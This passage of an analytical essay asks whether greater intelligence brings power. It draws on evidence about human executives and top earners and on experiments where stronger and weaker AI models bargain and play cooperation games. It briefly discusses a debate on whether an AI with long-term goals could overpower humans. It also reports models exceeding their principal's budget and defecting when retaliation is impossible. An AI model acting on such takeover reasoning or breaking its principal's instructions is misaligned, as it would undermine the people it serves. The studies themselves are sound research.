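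Knowing the scores reduced cooperation. After ten partnerships, people who could see scores opened with cooperation about 15 percentage points less often than people who couldn't. Contrary to Dai's story, most of the distrust came from the higher scorers. The higher scorer in a pair became about 12.5 points less likely to open with cooperation, and the effect was stronger when the gap in scores was wider. Lower scorers also opened with cooperation slightly less often, but Lambrecht and colleagues' estimates of their strategies over whole partnerships suggest that they trusted cleverer partners more. When scores were visible, lower scorers earned about 2.3 points less in opening rounds, while higher scorers' earnings didn't change significantly.

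This suggests that people don't automatically shun a partner for being clever. It doesn't directly test Dai's argument, because the higher scorers had no secret rounds in which they could cheat safely.

Lambrecht and colleagues also tested the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players gain only if they make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. When the favoured player got 48 points and the other 25, revealing the players' intelligence scores disrupted coordination, because higher scorers tried to force their own favourite. When the less favoured player got only 12, the higher scorers gave way. The researchers suggest that lower scorers had more reason to resist such an unequal deal, and that higher scorers gave way because they expected this.

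## Executives, leaders and high earners as evidence about intelligence

Boards appoint chief executives and voters elect politicians, so people who want power depend on how others treat them, as clever players did in the cooperation games. Those who succeed tend to be cleverer than average but are rarely the cleverest. Some writers infer that beyond a certain point, more intelligence adds little power.

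### The argument from rank

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman used evidence about leaders' intelligence to question whether an AI system with long-term goals could overpower humans who had other AI systems to help them. They cited a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues that matched Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance test to their later occupations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of about 113. Members of parliament scored 0.7 above average and mayors 0.6. Doctors scored 1.2 above average but earned a third as much as the chief executives.

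Barak and Edelman write that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers, which means an IQ of about 145. They consider whether companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, but doubt that firms would keep hiring the wrong people when they pay their chief executives so much.

Barak and Edelman's explanation is that nobody can predict the distant future very well. Complex weather models do much better than simple rules over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. They think leading a company is like making a long-range forecast, whereas an engineer's bridge design can be tested before anyone builds it. A reader objected that science needs long-term plans too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before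 Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

Even if the distant future is unpredictable, leaders make many decisions whose results arrive soon. Suppose one executive gets 55% of these right and another gets 50%. After 100 decisions each, the first has about a 74% chance of having got more right, and after 1,000 the chance is about 99%. So a slight advantage in judgement could matter a great deal over a career, unless a few unpredictable events outweigh everything else.

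Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, gives a different reason why the cleverest people aren't in charge. He argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. He says Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and it gives him a lot of authority. Patel suspects that extreme power is even less closely related to skill with abstract concepts than to height. He adds that games like Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning.

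Patel thinks intelligence pays off mainly for groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who writes that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with national outcomes, because people in smarter societies save and cooperate more.

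The evidence about nations is poor. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen compiled the best-known national IQ averages. Critics object that many come from small or unrepresentative samples and that others are estimates based on neighbouring countries. International school tests are more reliable, but rich countries can afford better schools and food, so a correlation between test scores and wealth doesn't show which caused the other. The experiments that grouped people by test score are better evidence for Patel's view, because the higher-scoring groups cooperated more, though only in a game that strongly rewarded cooperation.

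One reader replied on Dwarkesh Patel's blog that intelligence can matter for power even if other traits do too, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Another argued that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share what it has learned. If so, Patel's point about groups gives little reason to expect AI to be less powerful.

### What a modest correlation predicts

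The argument from rank relies on inferring how much ability helps people reach the top from the average ability of those already there. The two are easy to confuse, and a simple model shows how much they can differ.

Suppose that a person's rank depends on ability, *A*, and on everything else, *E*, such as luck, charm, ambition and family connections. We measure each in standard deviations from the average, and assume that *A* and *E* are independent and follow the usual bell curve. Let rank be

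*R* = 0.3*A* + 0.95*E*.

The correlation between ability and rank is then 0.3. Returns to ability never diminish in this model, because an extra 15 IQ points adds 0.3 to *R* whether a person starts at 85 or 130.

The top 0.1% of people by rank average 3.37 on *R*. If the correlation between ability and rank is 0.3, their average ability is 0.3 × 3.37, or about 1.01 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of only 115. An average of 145 would require a correlation of about 0.89, which would leave little room for anything else to matter. Barak and Edelman's expectation for the top 0.1% is therefore far too high. An average IQ of about 113 among leaders is roughly what we would expect if ability helped at every level and many other things helped too.

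We can also use the model to calculate each person's chance of reaching the top 0.1%:

| IQ | Chance of reaching the top 0.1% | Compared with someone of average IQ |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 0.06% | 1 |
| **115** | 0.17% | 2.9 times |
| **130** | 0.45% | 7.5 times |
| **145** | 1.1% | 18 times |

In a population of a million, a person with an IQ of 145 is about 18 times as likely as an average person to reach the top 1,000. But only about 1,350 people have an IQ of 145 or more, and about 19 of them reach the top 1,000. Most of the other places go to people who are less clever but luckier or more charming, because there are so many more of them.

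In the model, intelligence can greatly improve a person's odds of reaching the top, but it doesn't decide most contests. Almost 99% of people with an IQ of 145 don't reach the top 0.1%. The smarter of two randomly chosen people has the higher rank only about 60% of the time, and even someone with an IQ of 145 outranks an average person only about 75% of the time.

This doesn't show that returns to intelligence really are constant. It shows that the average IQ of leaders can't tell us whether they are.

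### Swedish conscripts who became chief executives

The best data on executives come from Sweden, where military service was compulsory and the army tested nearly every man at 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the test results to the later careers of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

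They found that the median chief executive of a large company, one with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), scored higher than 83% of men on the test of cognitive ability. He did better than 92% on a psychologist's rating of qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability.

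In a statistical model that predicted who would become a chief executive, the psychologist's rating received 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. An extra centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points. Patel's guess that height matters more than intelligence still looks wrong for business leaders, though heads of state could be different. The large-company executives were about 0.7 standard deviations above average in height and had scored about 1.0 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability.

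Adams and colleagues also report how many executives had received each test score. The army divided scores into nine groups, with 5 in the middle and about 4% of men in group 9. From their figures, we can calculate how many of every 100,000 men in each group went on to run a company, by the value of its assets in kronor:

| Test score | Under 100 million | 100 million to 1 billion | 1 to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
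|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 1,700 | 187 | 34 | 4 |
| **6** | 2,200 | 344 | 58 | 15 |
| **7** | 2,620 | 483 | 114 | 27 |
| **8** | 2,910 | 603 | 140 | 32 |
| **9** | 2,720 | 650 | 167 | 47 |

A man in the top group was about 12 times as likely as one in the middle group to run a large company, even though the average large-company executive had an IQ equivalent to only about 116. The chance of running a company with more than 100 million kronor in assets rose through to the highest group, while the chance of running one of the smallest companies fell slightly at the top.

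That fall may have occurred because very able men preferred other careers. About 22% of men in group 9 were doctors, lawyers, engineers or finance professionals, compared with about 14% in group 8. Among the other men, about 3.5% in group 9 and 3.4% in group 8 ran a small company, so the fall disappears. This calculation is rough because some men may have been both engineers and executives.

The figures for large companies give some support to the idea of diminishing returns. In the model above, a correlation of about 0.27 would produce executives with the same average score, but it would put about 35 of the 148 large-company executives in the top group and about 10 in the lowest four groups. The real numbers were 25 and 1. Perhaps almost nobody below a certain level of ability can run a large company, and ability beyond that level helps somewhat less than the model assumes. But the shortfall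 of ten men in the top group could be partly due to chance, and some men in that group may have gone into other careers.

### Plentiful talent and scarce posts

Adams and colleagues conclude that large companies aren't short of ability. They combined the three traits and counted the men who did better overall than the median large-company executive. About 18,000 of these men worked in corporate management, more than 100 for each large-company executive, and 3,610 of them ran smaller companies. A lack of interest in business therefore can't explain why so few of them came to run large ones.

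This is fairly strong evidence that the test scores are not sufficient for success, but weaker evidence that more ability would be useless. With 148 posts and 18,000 well-qualified managers, nearly all the managers must miss out, however the companies choose. Making everyone cleverer wouldn't create more places at the top. Rank measures relative advantage, not how much a clever engineer or manager adds to what a company produces.

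Comparisons between occupations have the same problem, because an occupation's average score reflects who can get in as well as what helps people once they are there. Swedish doctors scored higher than chief executives, but this doesn't prove that intelligence is more useful in medicine. Medical schools select students largely by academic results, while people can become chief executives by founding or inheriting a company.

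Heirs who ran their family's company had scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower than executives of companies with no family control. Owners who choose a son or grandson have a very small pool to choose from, so heirs' average score is weak evidence about what makes a good executive. However, founders had scored almost as low as heirs, which is evidence that inheritance alone doesn't explain the lower scores. Adams and colleagues suggest that people can have business acumen without high scores.

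Pay rose with ability among the executives themselves. An executive who had scored one standard deviation higher earned about 13% more, or about 7% more than others who ran companies of the same size. The relationship still looked close to a straight line when the researchers split the top test group into four parts, each about 1% of the population. But these increases are small compared with the pay gap between executives and the general population. Large-company executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still almost 10 times as much after the researchers allowed for all three traits.

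It is harder to tell whether cleverer executives run companies better. Adams and colleagues looked at men who had led at least two firms, to separate the executive's influence from the firm's. Companies led by men with higher scores had more debt and made slightly more acquisitions, but their operating returns were about 0.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of ability. The researchers suggest that struggling firms may seek out better executives, which would make the executives look worse than they are. The result was only just statistically significant, and it was one of 18 they checked.

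Another reason ability looks less important when we study only people who have already succeeded is that they differ so little in rank. In the model with a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between ability and rank within the top 1% is only about 0.1. A researcher who interviewed only executives could conclude that intelligence hardly matters, even if it had helped all of them become executives.

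Wealthy parents could also explain part of the link between test scores and success, since they can pay for tutors and make introductions. Adams and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing brothers. After allowing for education, they found that a man who had scored one standard deviation higher than his brother earned about 7% more. The estimate for men from different families was no larger, so family wealth is unlikely to be the main explanation.

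### A plateau in Sweden but not in Finland or Norway

Earnings measure success more finely than job titles do. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched test scores to wages for 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners had scored slightly lower than those just below them, although they earned twice as much as men in the next 2% or so, according to Linköping University (2023).

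Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute the plateau to family background and luck. Someone who gets an early break may find later successes easier, whatever their ability. Oikofuge's blog article *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which this process makes the most successful people less skilled on average than those just below them.

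This can happen even when skill helps at every stage. Suppose there are 100 brilliant people and 1,000 good ones. Of the brilliant people, 40 get high incomes and 2 get enormous ones. Of the good people, 100 get high incomes and 10 get enormous ones. Brilliant people are four times as likely to earn a high income and twice as likely to earn an enormous one. But they make up 29% of those with high incomes and only 17% of those with enormous incomes, so average ability falls at the very top. The Swedish dip therefore doesn't show that being cleverer stops helping, although it suggests that luck or connections matter more for the largest incomes.

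The plateau may also be peculiar to the Swedish data. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish men, using army tests and earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. His strictest sample contained 336,000 men. The Finnish and Swedish results were very similar up to about the 90th percentile of earnings. Above that, average ability in Finland rose faster instead of levelling off. The average man in the top 1% of earners was at the 80th percentile for cognitive ability, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. In the top 1%, 29% had scores in the highest of the nine groups, whereas in Sweden the share with such scores fell steeply above the 97th percentile of earnings.

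Terviö also looked at earnings for each level of ability, which is closer to what we want to know. Earnings rank rose steadily with ability from about the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, and slightly more steeply above that. He found this even though the Finnish data replace every wage in the top 1% with the same typical figure, which should make the relationship look flatter than it is.

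He joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to study over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners had scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, and average ability rose fastest near the top in both countries. Low scorers were almost absent from the top earners, but some high scorers earned very little. We would expect this if ability were nearly necessary for the highest earnings but far from sufficient.

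Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that high earners may be better able to convert wages into capital income in one country than in the other, or that some future high earners in Sweden didn't take the test seriously. He couldn't think of any economic reason why such similar countries would reward ability so differently. Results from two countries, with much larger samples, count against a general plateau, but it would be unwise to dismiss the Swedish result until somebody explains it.

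### Leaders whom their colleagues rated

Intelligence might help people get promoted and then make them worse leaders. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) compared leaders' test scores with how others saw their leadership. Fradera (2017), in *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, reports that the sample was 379 middle managers at private companies in 30 mainly European countries.

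Inverse's *Highly Intelligent People Make Terrible Leaders, Say Scientists* reports on managers with an average IQ of 111. Cleverer managers generally got better ratings, but the relationship began to reverse above an IQ of about 120. Managers above that level made less use of leadership styles that tend to work well. They didn't use bad styles more than other managers, so the headline is an exaggeration.

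This is the most direct evidence that extra intelligence can be a disadvantage to a leader, but it comes mainly from subordinates' opinions. The University of Lausanne quotes Antonakis as expecting less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge a leader by results. A manager whose explanations nobody understands may get poor ratings but still make good decisions. The best level of intelligence may also depend on the team, since an IQ of 130 could be a barrier in one office but ordinary in another.

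The number of very clever managers was probably small too. If the managers' scores were as spread out as the general population's, about 100 of them would have had an IQ above 120. Managers' scores are usually closer together, so the real number may have been lower.

Promotion could produce such a decline by itself. Suppose half of a firm's employees are clever and half are charming, and the two traits are unrelated. The firm promotes everyone who has at least one of them. Half of its clever managers are charming, but all of its other managers are, because charm was their only way to get promoted. Subordinates would rate the clever managers lower on average, even though clever employees were no less charming than anyone else. To find out whether intelligence itself harms leadership, researchers would have to include people the firm didn't promote, or assign leaders to teams at random.

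### When low rank hides ability

Rank can also affect how intelligent someone appears. In 1999 Christine Drea and Kim Wallen reported an experiment in which rhesus monkeys learned which containers held food. Low-ranking monkeys did badly when dominant monkeys were present, but about as well as the dominant monkeys when the researchers tested the two groups separately. The low-ranking monkeys had learned the task but were "playing dumb" around the dominant ones.

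This makes sense for an animal that can't defend what it finds. Belle, the chimpanzee who sat on hidden food until Rock left, had a similar reason to conceal what she knew. Rank would cause the difference in scores when the monkeys were tested as a whole group, but a researcher who ran only that test would conclude that the dominant monkeys were cleverer and might suppose that intelligence had earned them their rank.

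Something similar could happen in an office where junior staff avoid correcting the boss. This can't explain much of the Nordic results, because the armies tested the men years before they became executives or high earners. It matters more for studies that test people or animals after they have gained their rank, especially when rivals or superiors are watching.

### Evidence that would show a plateau

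If intelligence stops helping above some level, people above that level should be no more likely to succeed than people at it. To check this, researchers need to compare chances of success at different levels of ability, using a test that distinguishes between very high scores. The Swedish army's nine score groups are too broad for that, since they put an IQ of 127 in the same group as an IQ of 145.

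The measure of success also has to be common enough. Among the 1.3 million Swedish men, we would expect about 1,700 to have an IQ of 145 or more. If they ran very large companies at the same rate as everyone else in the top test group, we would expect only about one such executive. So we can't tell, even from data on a whole country's men, whether an IQ above 145 helps someone run a company of that size.

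The top 0.1% of earners would make a better test. With a correlation of 0.3 and constant returns, about 24 of those 1,700 men should be among them. If returns stopped at an IQ of 130, only about 8 should be. Researchers could tell these numbers apart, particularly if they combined data from several countries. A count near 8 would be evidence of a plateau if the cleverest men had wanted high incomes as much as the others did. To check this, researchers could compare men who had entered the same profession, or brothers with similar ambitions.

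The most convincing evidence about leadership would come from an organisation that assigned leaders to similar teams at random and then measured what the teams achieved. If teams did no better under leaders with an IQ of 145 than under leaders with an IQ of 130, an IQ above 130 would bring no further advantage in that job. Barak and Edelman's explanation predicts, more specifically, that the advantage of cleverer leaders should shrink as decisions take longer to play out.

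Even a plateau among humans would be weak evidence about much greater minds, because humans may be too alike. Yudkowsky made this point when Chollet appealed to people with exceptionally high IQs. A team leader with an IQ of 145 can still attend only a few meetings a day and read only a small part of what the team writes.

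## Stronger and weaker AI models in the same market

Researchers can easily assign AI models to roles at random, then run the same contest again with the assignments changed. Few companies would assign their leaders at random. Random assignment avoids the main problem with evidence from executives and high earners, who differ from other people in much more than intelligence. The experiments use language models, which are programs that learn to write and reason from huge amounts of text. Developers usually offer a large, strong version and a smaller, cheaper one. The strong version does better on many kinds of task, so its strength is not defined by how well it bargains, and experiments can test whether it also bargains better.

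### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long market in which AI agents traded its employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the messaging app the company uses, without consulting anyone.

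The researchers ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods. They didn't learn which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had completed a survey.

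Many people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so the researchers could compare how the same person did with each model. They could also compare prices for the same item.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Deals per person** | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| **Chance that a listed item sold** | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| **Price when selling** | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
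| **Price when buying** | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| **Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7)** | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so a difference of $2.50 is substantial. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus handled the sale and $38 when Haiku did.

When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. The two averages may cover different goods, so the $5.55 gap isn't a reliable measure of how much buyers overpaid because they had a weaker agent. For the same item, a Haiku buyer paid an estimated $2.45 more than an Opus buyer. The agents chose which deals to pursue, and Anthropic warns that the estimates may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

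Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After the researchers adjusted for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not significant. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others.

The participants hardly noticed which model they had. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once and ranked the results, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance. They had seen the results of all four markets, so they could have compared prices. Perhaps they cared more about which things they ended up with than about a few dollars.

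The participants were volunteers from a single company, the stakes were low, and three of the four markets were imaginary. Both models came from that company, which has since replaced them with stronger ones. Unlike the normal players in Wei Dai's "Smart Losers" example, participants could not avoid the stronger agents. People may well react to an opponent's supposed ability. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, found that 72 students named lower numbers in a guessing game when they believed they were playing AI models.

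### Whose money the stronger agents won

The price effects in Project Deal were transfers, because a higher price helps the seller exactly as much as it hurts the buyer. If we add the two estimates together, an item would sell for $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than in the reverse case, but only 23 cents more between two Opus agents than between two Haiku agents. Upgrading one person's agent would therefore save or earn them a few dollars, while upgrading everyone's would barely change prices.

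The extra deals could be different, because trade can benefit both sides. If Opus found willing buyers whom Haiku would have missed, it increased the total gain. But it may also have taken deals that another agent would have made, and comparing people within the mixed markets can't distinguish the two. Deals also don't always benefit both sides. For example, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

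Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied haggling in which any gain in price for one side was an equal loss for the other. Nine models bargained over real products, including electronics, cars and houses, and each played both buyer and seller against every model. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, weaker sellers received about 9.5% less on average and weaker buyers paid about 2% more. The worst seller, GPT-3.5, received 14% less.

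These percentages are of the sale price, so the effect on profit is larger. A seller who gets $90.50 instead of $100 for something that cost $80 loses almost half the profit. However, Zhu and colleagues called DeepSeek-R1 strong partly because it had done well in the same haggling, which comes close to assuming the result. Their test of six sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, avoids this problem, and the larger versions got better deals both as buyers and as sellers.

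OpenAI's o3 was the best at negotiating prices in its favour, but it closed relatively few deals, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the largest total profits as sellers. Some weak models also broke their instructions. The smaller of the two Qwen models in the main experiment exceeded its buyer's budget about 12% of the time, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

Stronger models generally did better in other bargaining studies. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), o3 kept 44% to 50% of the gains from trade as a buyer, while the weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 17% to 30%. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that differences between models grew when prices came from a real online catalogue. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its results, except within Google's Gemini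 series.

Models can also fail to use an advantage they have. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), copies of the same model bargained with each other, and sometimes only one of them knew what the item was worth to both sides. The uninformed side did better than when both were informed. The informed model conceded more, perhaps because knowing a good deal was possible made it settle instead of holding out.

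### When both sides upgrade

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) measured the total profit and how the two sides divided it. In their game, a seller and a shop agree on how many units the shop will buy and how much it will pay. Only the shop knows whether demand is high or low. The two sides share an interest in choosing the right quantity, because the wrong one reduces the total profit, but they have opposed interests in the payment.

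In one part of the experiment, the researchers paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table gives the buyer's average share of the profit.

| | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller uses GPT-5-mini** | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| **Seller uses GPT-5.2** | 35.2% | 37.9% |

Each side gets a larger share with GPT-5.2, whichever model the other side uses. If choosing a model were itself a game and both models cost the same, the only equilibrium would be for both sides to use GPT-5.2. The buyer's share would then be 37.9%, less than the 41.9% it gets when both use the weaker model.

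If both sides switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, their combined profit would grow slightly. Two copies of GPT-5.2 achieved about 98% of the best possible profit, compared with about 94% for two copies of GPT-5-mini, a figure calculated from the published averages. But the buyer's share would fall from 41.9% to 37.9%, so its profit would drop from about 39% of the best possible total to about 37%. The seller would gain the entire increase plus the amount the buyer lost.

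The value of an upgrade also depends on the other side's model. Upgrading gains the buyer 10.4 percentage points against a weak seller but only 2.7 against a strong one. It gains the seller 6.7 points against a weak buyer and 14.4 against a strong one. So only the seller gains more from upgrading when the other side has upgraded, as in an arms race.

The gains in total profit were clearer when Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each bargaining with a copy of itself. The companies' leading models achieved 98.9% of the best possible profit, the middle ones 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%. The weakest models also accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the leading models never did.

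However, the leading models took longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the weakest. Each round of delay reduced the value of a side's profit by 10% to 60%. After this reduction, the leading models kept 65.3% of the best possible profit and the weakest 65.4%. Greater ability therefore increased the total profit only if delay did little harm. That may often be true in practice, since two AI models can exchange offers in seconds.

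How much each side lost by waiting affected the division of profit more than the models' ability did. Changing those losses shifted the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, compared with about 17 for changing which side had the stronger of the two OpenAI models. The division also depended on which company made the model. When leading models from different companies bargained with each other, Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% of the profit as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27%.

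### Reasoning and free-riding

Bargainers can divide a gain, but players in a public goods game face the same free-rider problem as the groups in Gavrilets's model. Suppose four players each have one point, which they can keep or put into a common pot that is doubled and split equally among all four. If all contribute, each ends up with 2 points. If three contribute, they each end up with 1.5 and the free-rider ends up with 2.5. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 1.

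*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In a single round of a public goods game, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and its reasoning model o1 in only 20. With reasoning, contributions from Google's model fell from 100 to 2, but those from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 99 to 93. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models become free-riders.

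The researchers then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, so greater reasoning ability was a relative advantage. But groups of only o1 averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o. GPT-4o also contributed less over time alongside o1.

These models differ in training as well as in reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the decision in steps. Its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. This is better evidence that reasoning caused the change, but the steps may also have changed the model's goal. In one five-step trial, the last step included ensuring its own interest. The model might have contributed more if it had been asked to consider the group's total at that point.

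Later experiments suggest that reasoning doesn't determine whether a model free-rides or cooperates. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which players gain from cooperating but are tempted to defect, and told each model to maximise its own points. In single-round games, all the recent models nearly always defected, whether they used reasoning or not. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, and it scored the lowest.

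*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. According to one explanation it discusses, better reasoning moves a model towards whatever its stated incentives reward, so whether reasoning models defect more or cooperate more should depend on which is rewarded.

### When selection favours cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues tested the same models in games with rules that make cooperation worthwhile. In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, so a defector could lose the partner's cooperation in later rounds. In a second, players could let a mediator choose for them. The mediator might, for example, cooperate only if both players had delegated to it. In a third, players could sign contracts to pay each other for particular actions.

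The researchers then simulated selection, starting with equal numbers of each model and letting those with higher payoffs become more common. The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Average payoff before selection | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Single round** | 7% | 2% |
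| **Repeated rounds** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

GPT-4o had the lowest average payoff before selection in all four versions. In the single-round games, selection removed it and left everyone worse off. Under the other rules, selection also favoured models that earned more for themselves, but the average payoff rose.

The contract games also show that a gain taken from weaker players can disappear. Before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, so part of its payoff came at other players' expense. After selection it earned 100%, because the models it had profited from had become rare.

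Changing partners made cooperation much harder. When models met a new player each round and could see that player's record, they reached only 32% of the gain from full cooperation. When they could also see the records of that player's past partners, they reached 23%, although in theory the extra information should make cooperation easier to sustain.

More memory can also do harm by reducing cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it was given a history of one past round, but in only 25% when it was given 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round, regardless of how much history it was given.

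A model's strength is a poor guide to how cooperative it will be. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or whether it used reasoning. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's.

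Anthropic's Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%, but the two groups faced different opponents. The larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the Haiku models also played against other AI models, some of which almost always defected. Most of Anthropic's models cooperated mainly with partners that had just cooperated, so the difference in opponents, rather than in model strength, could explain part of the gap.

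A high overall cooperation rate can also hide consistent defection in the last round. The models in Affonso's repeated prisoner's dilemmas were told that there would be ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, giving up points that a purely selfish player would have taken.
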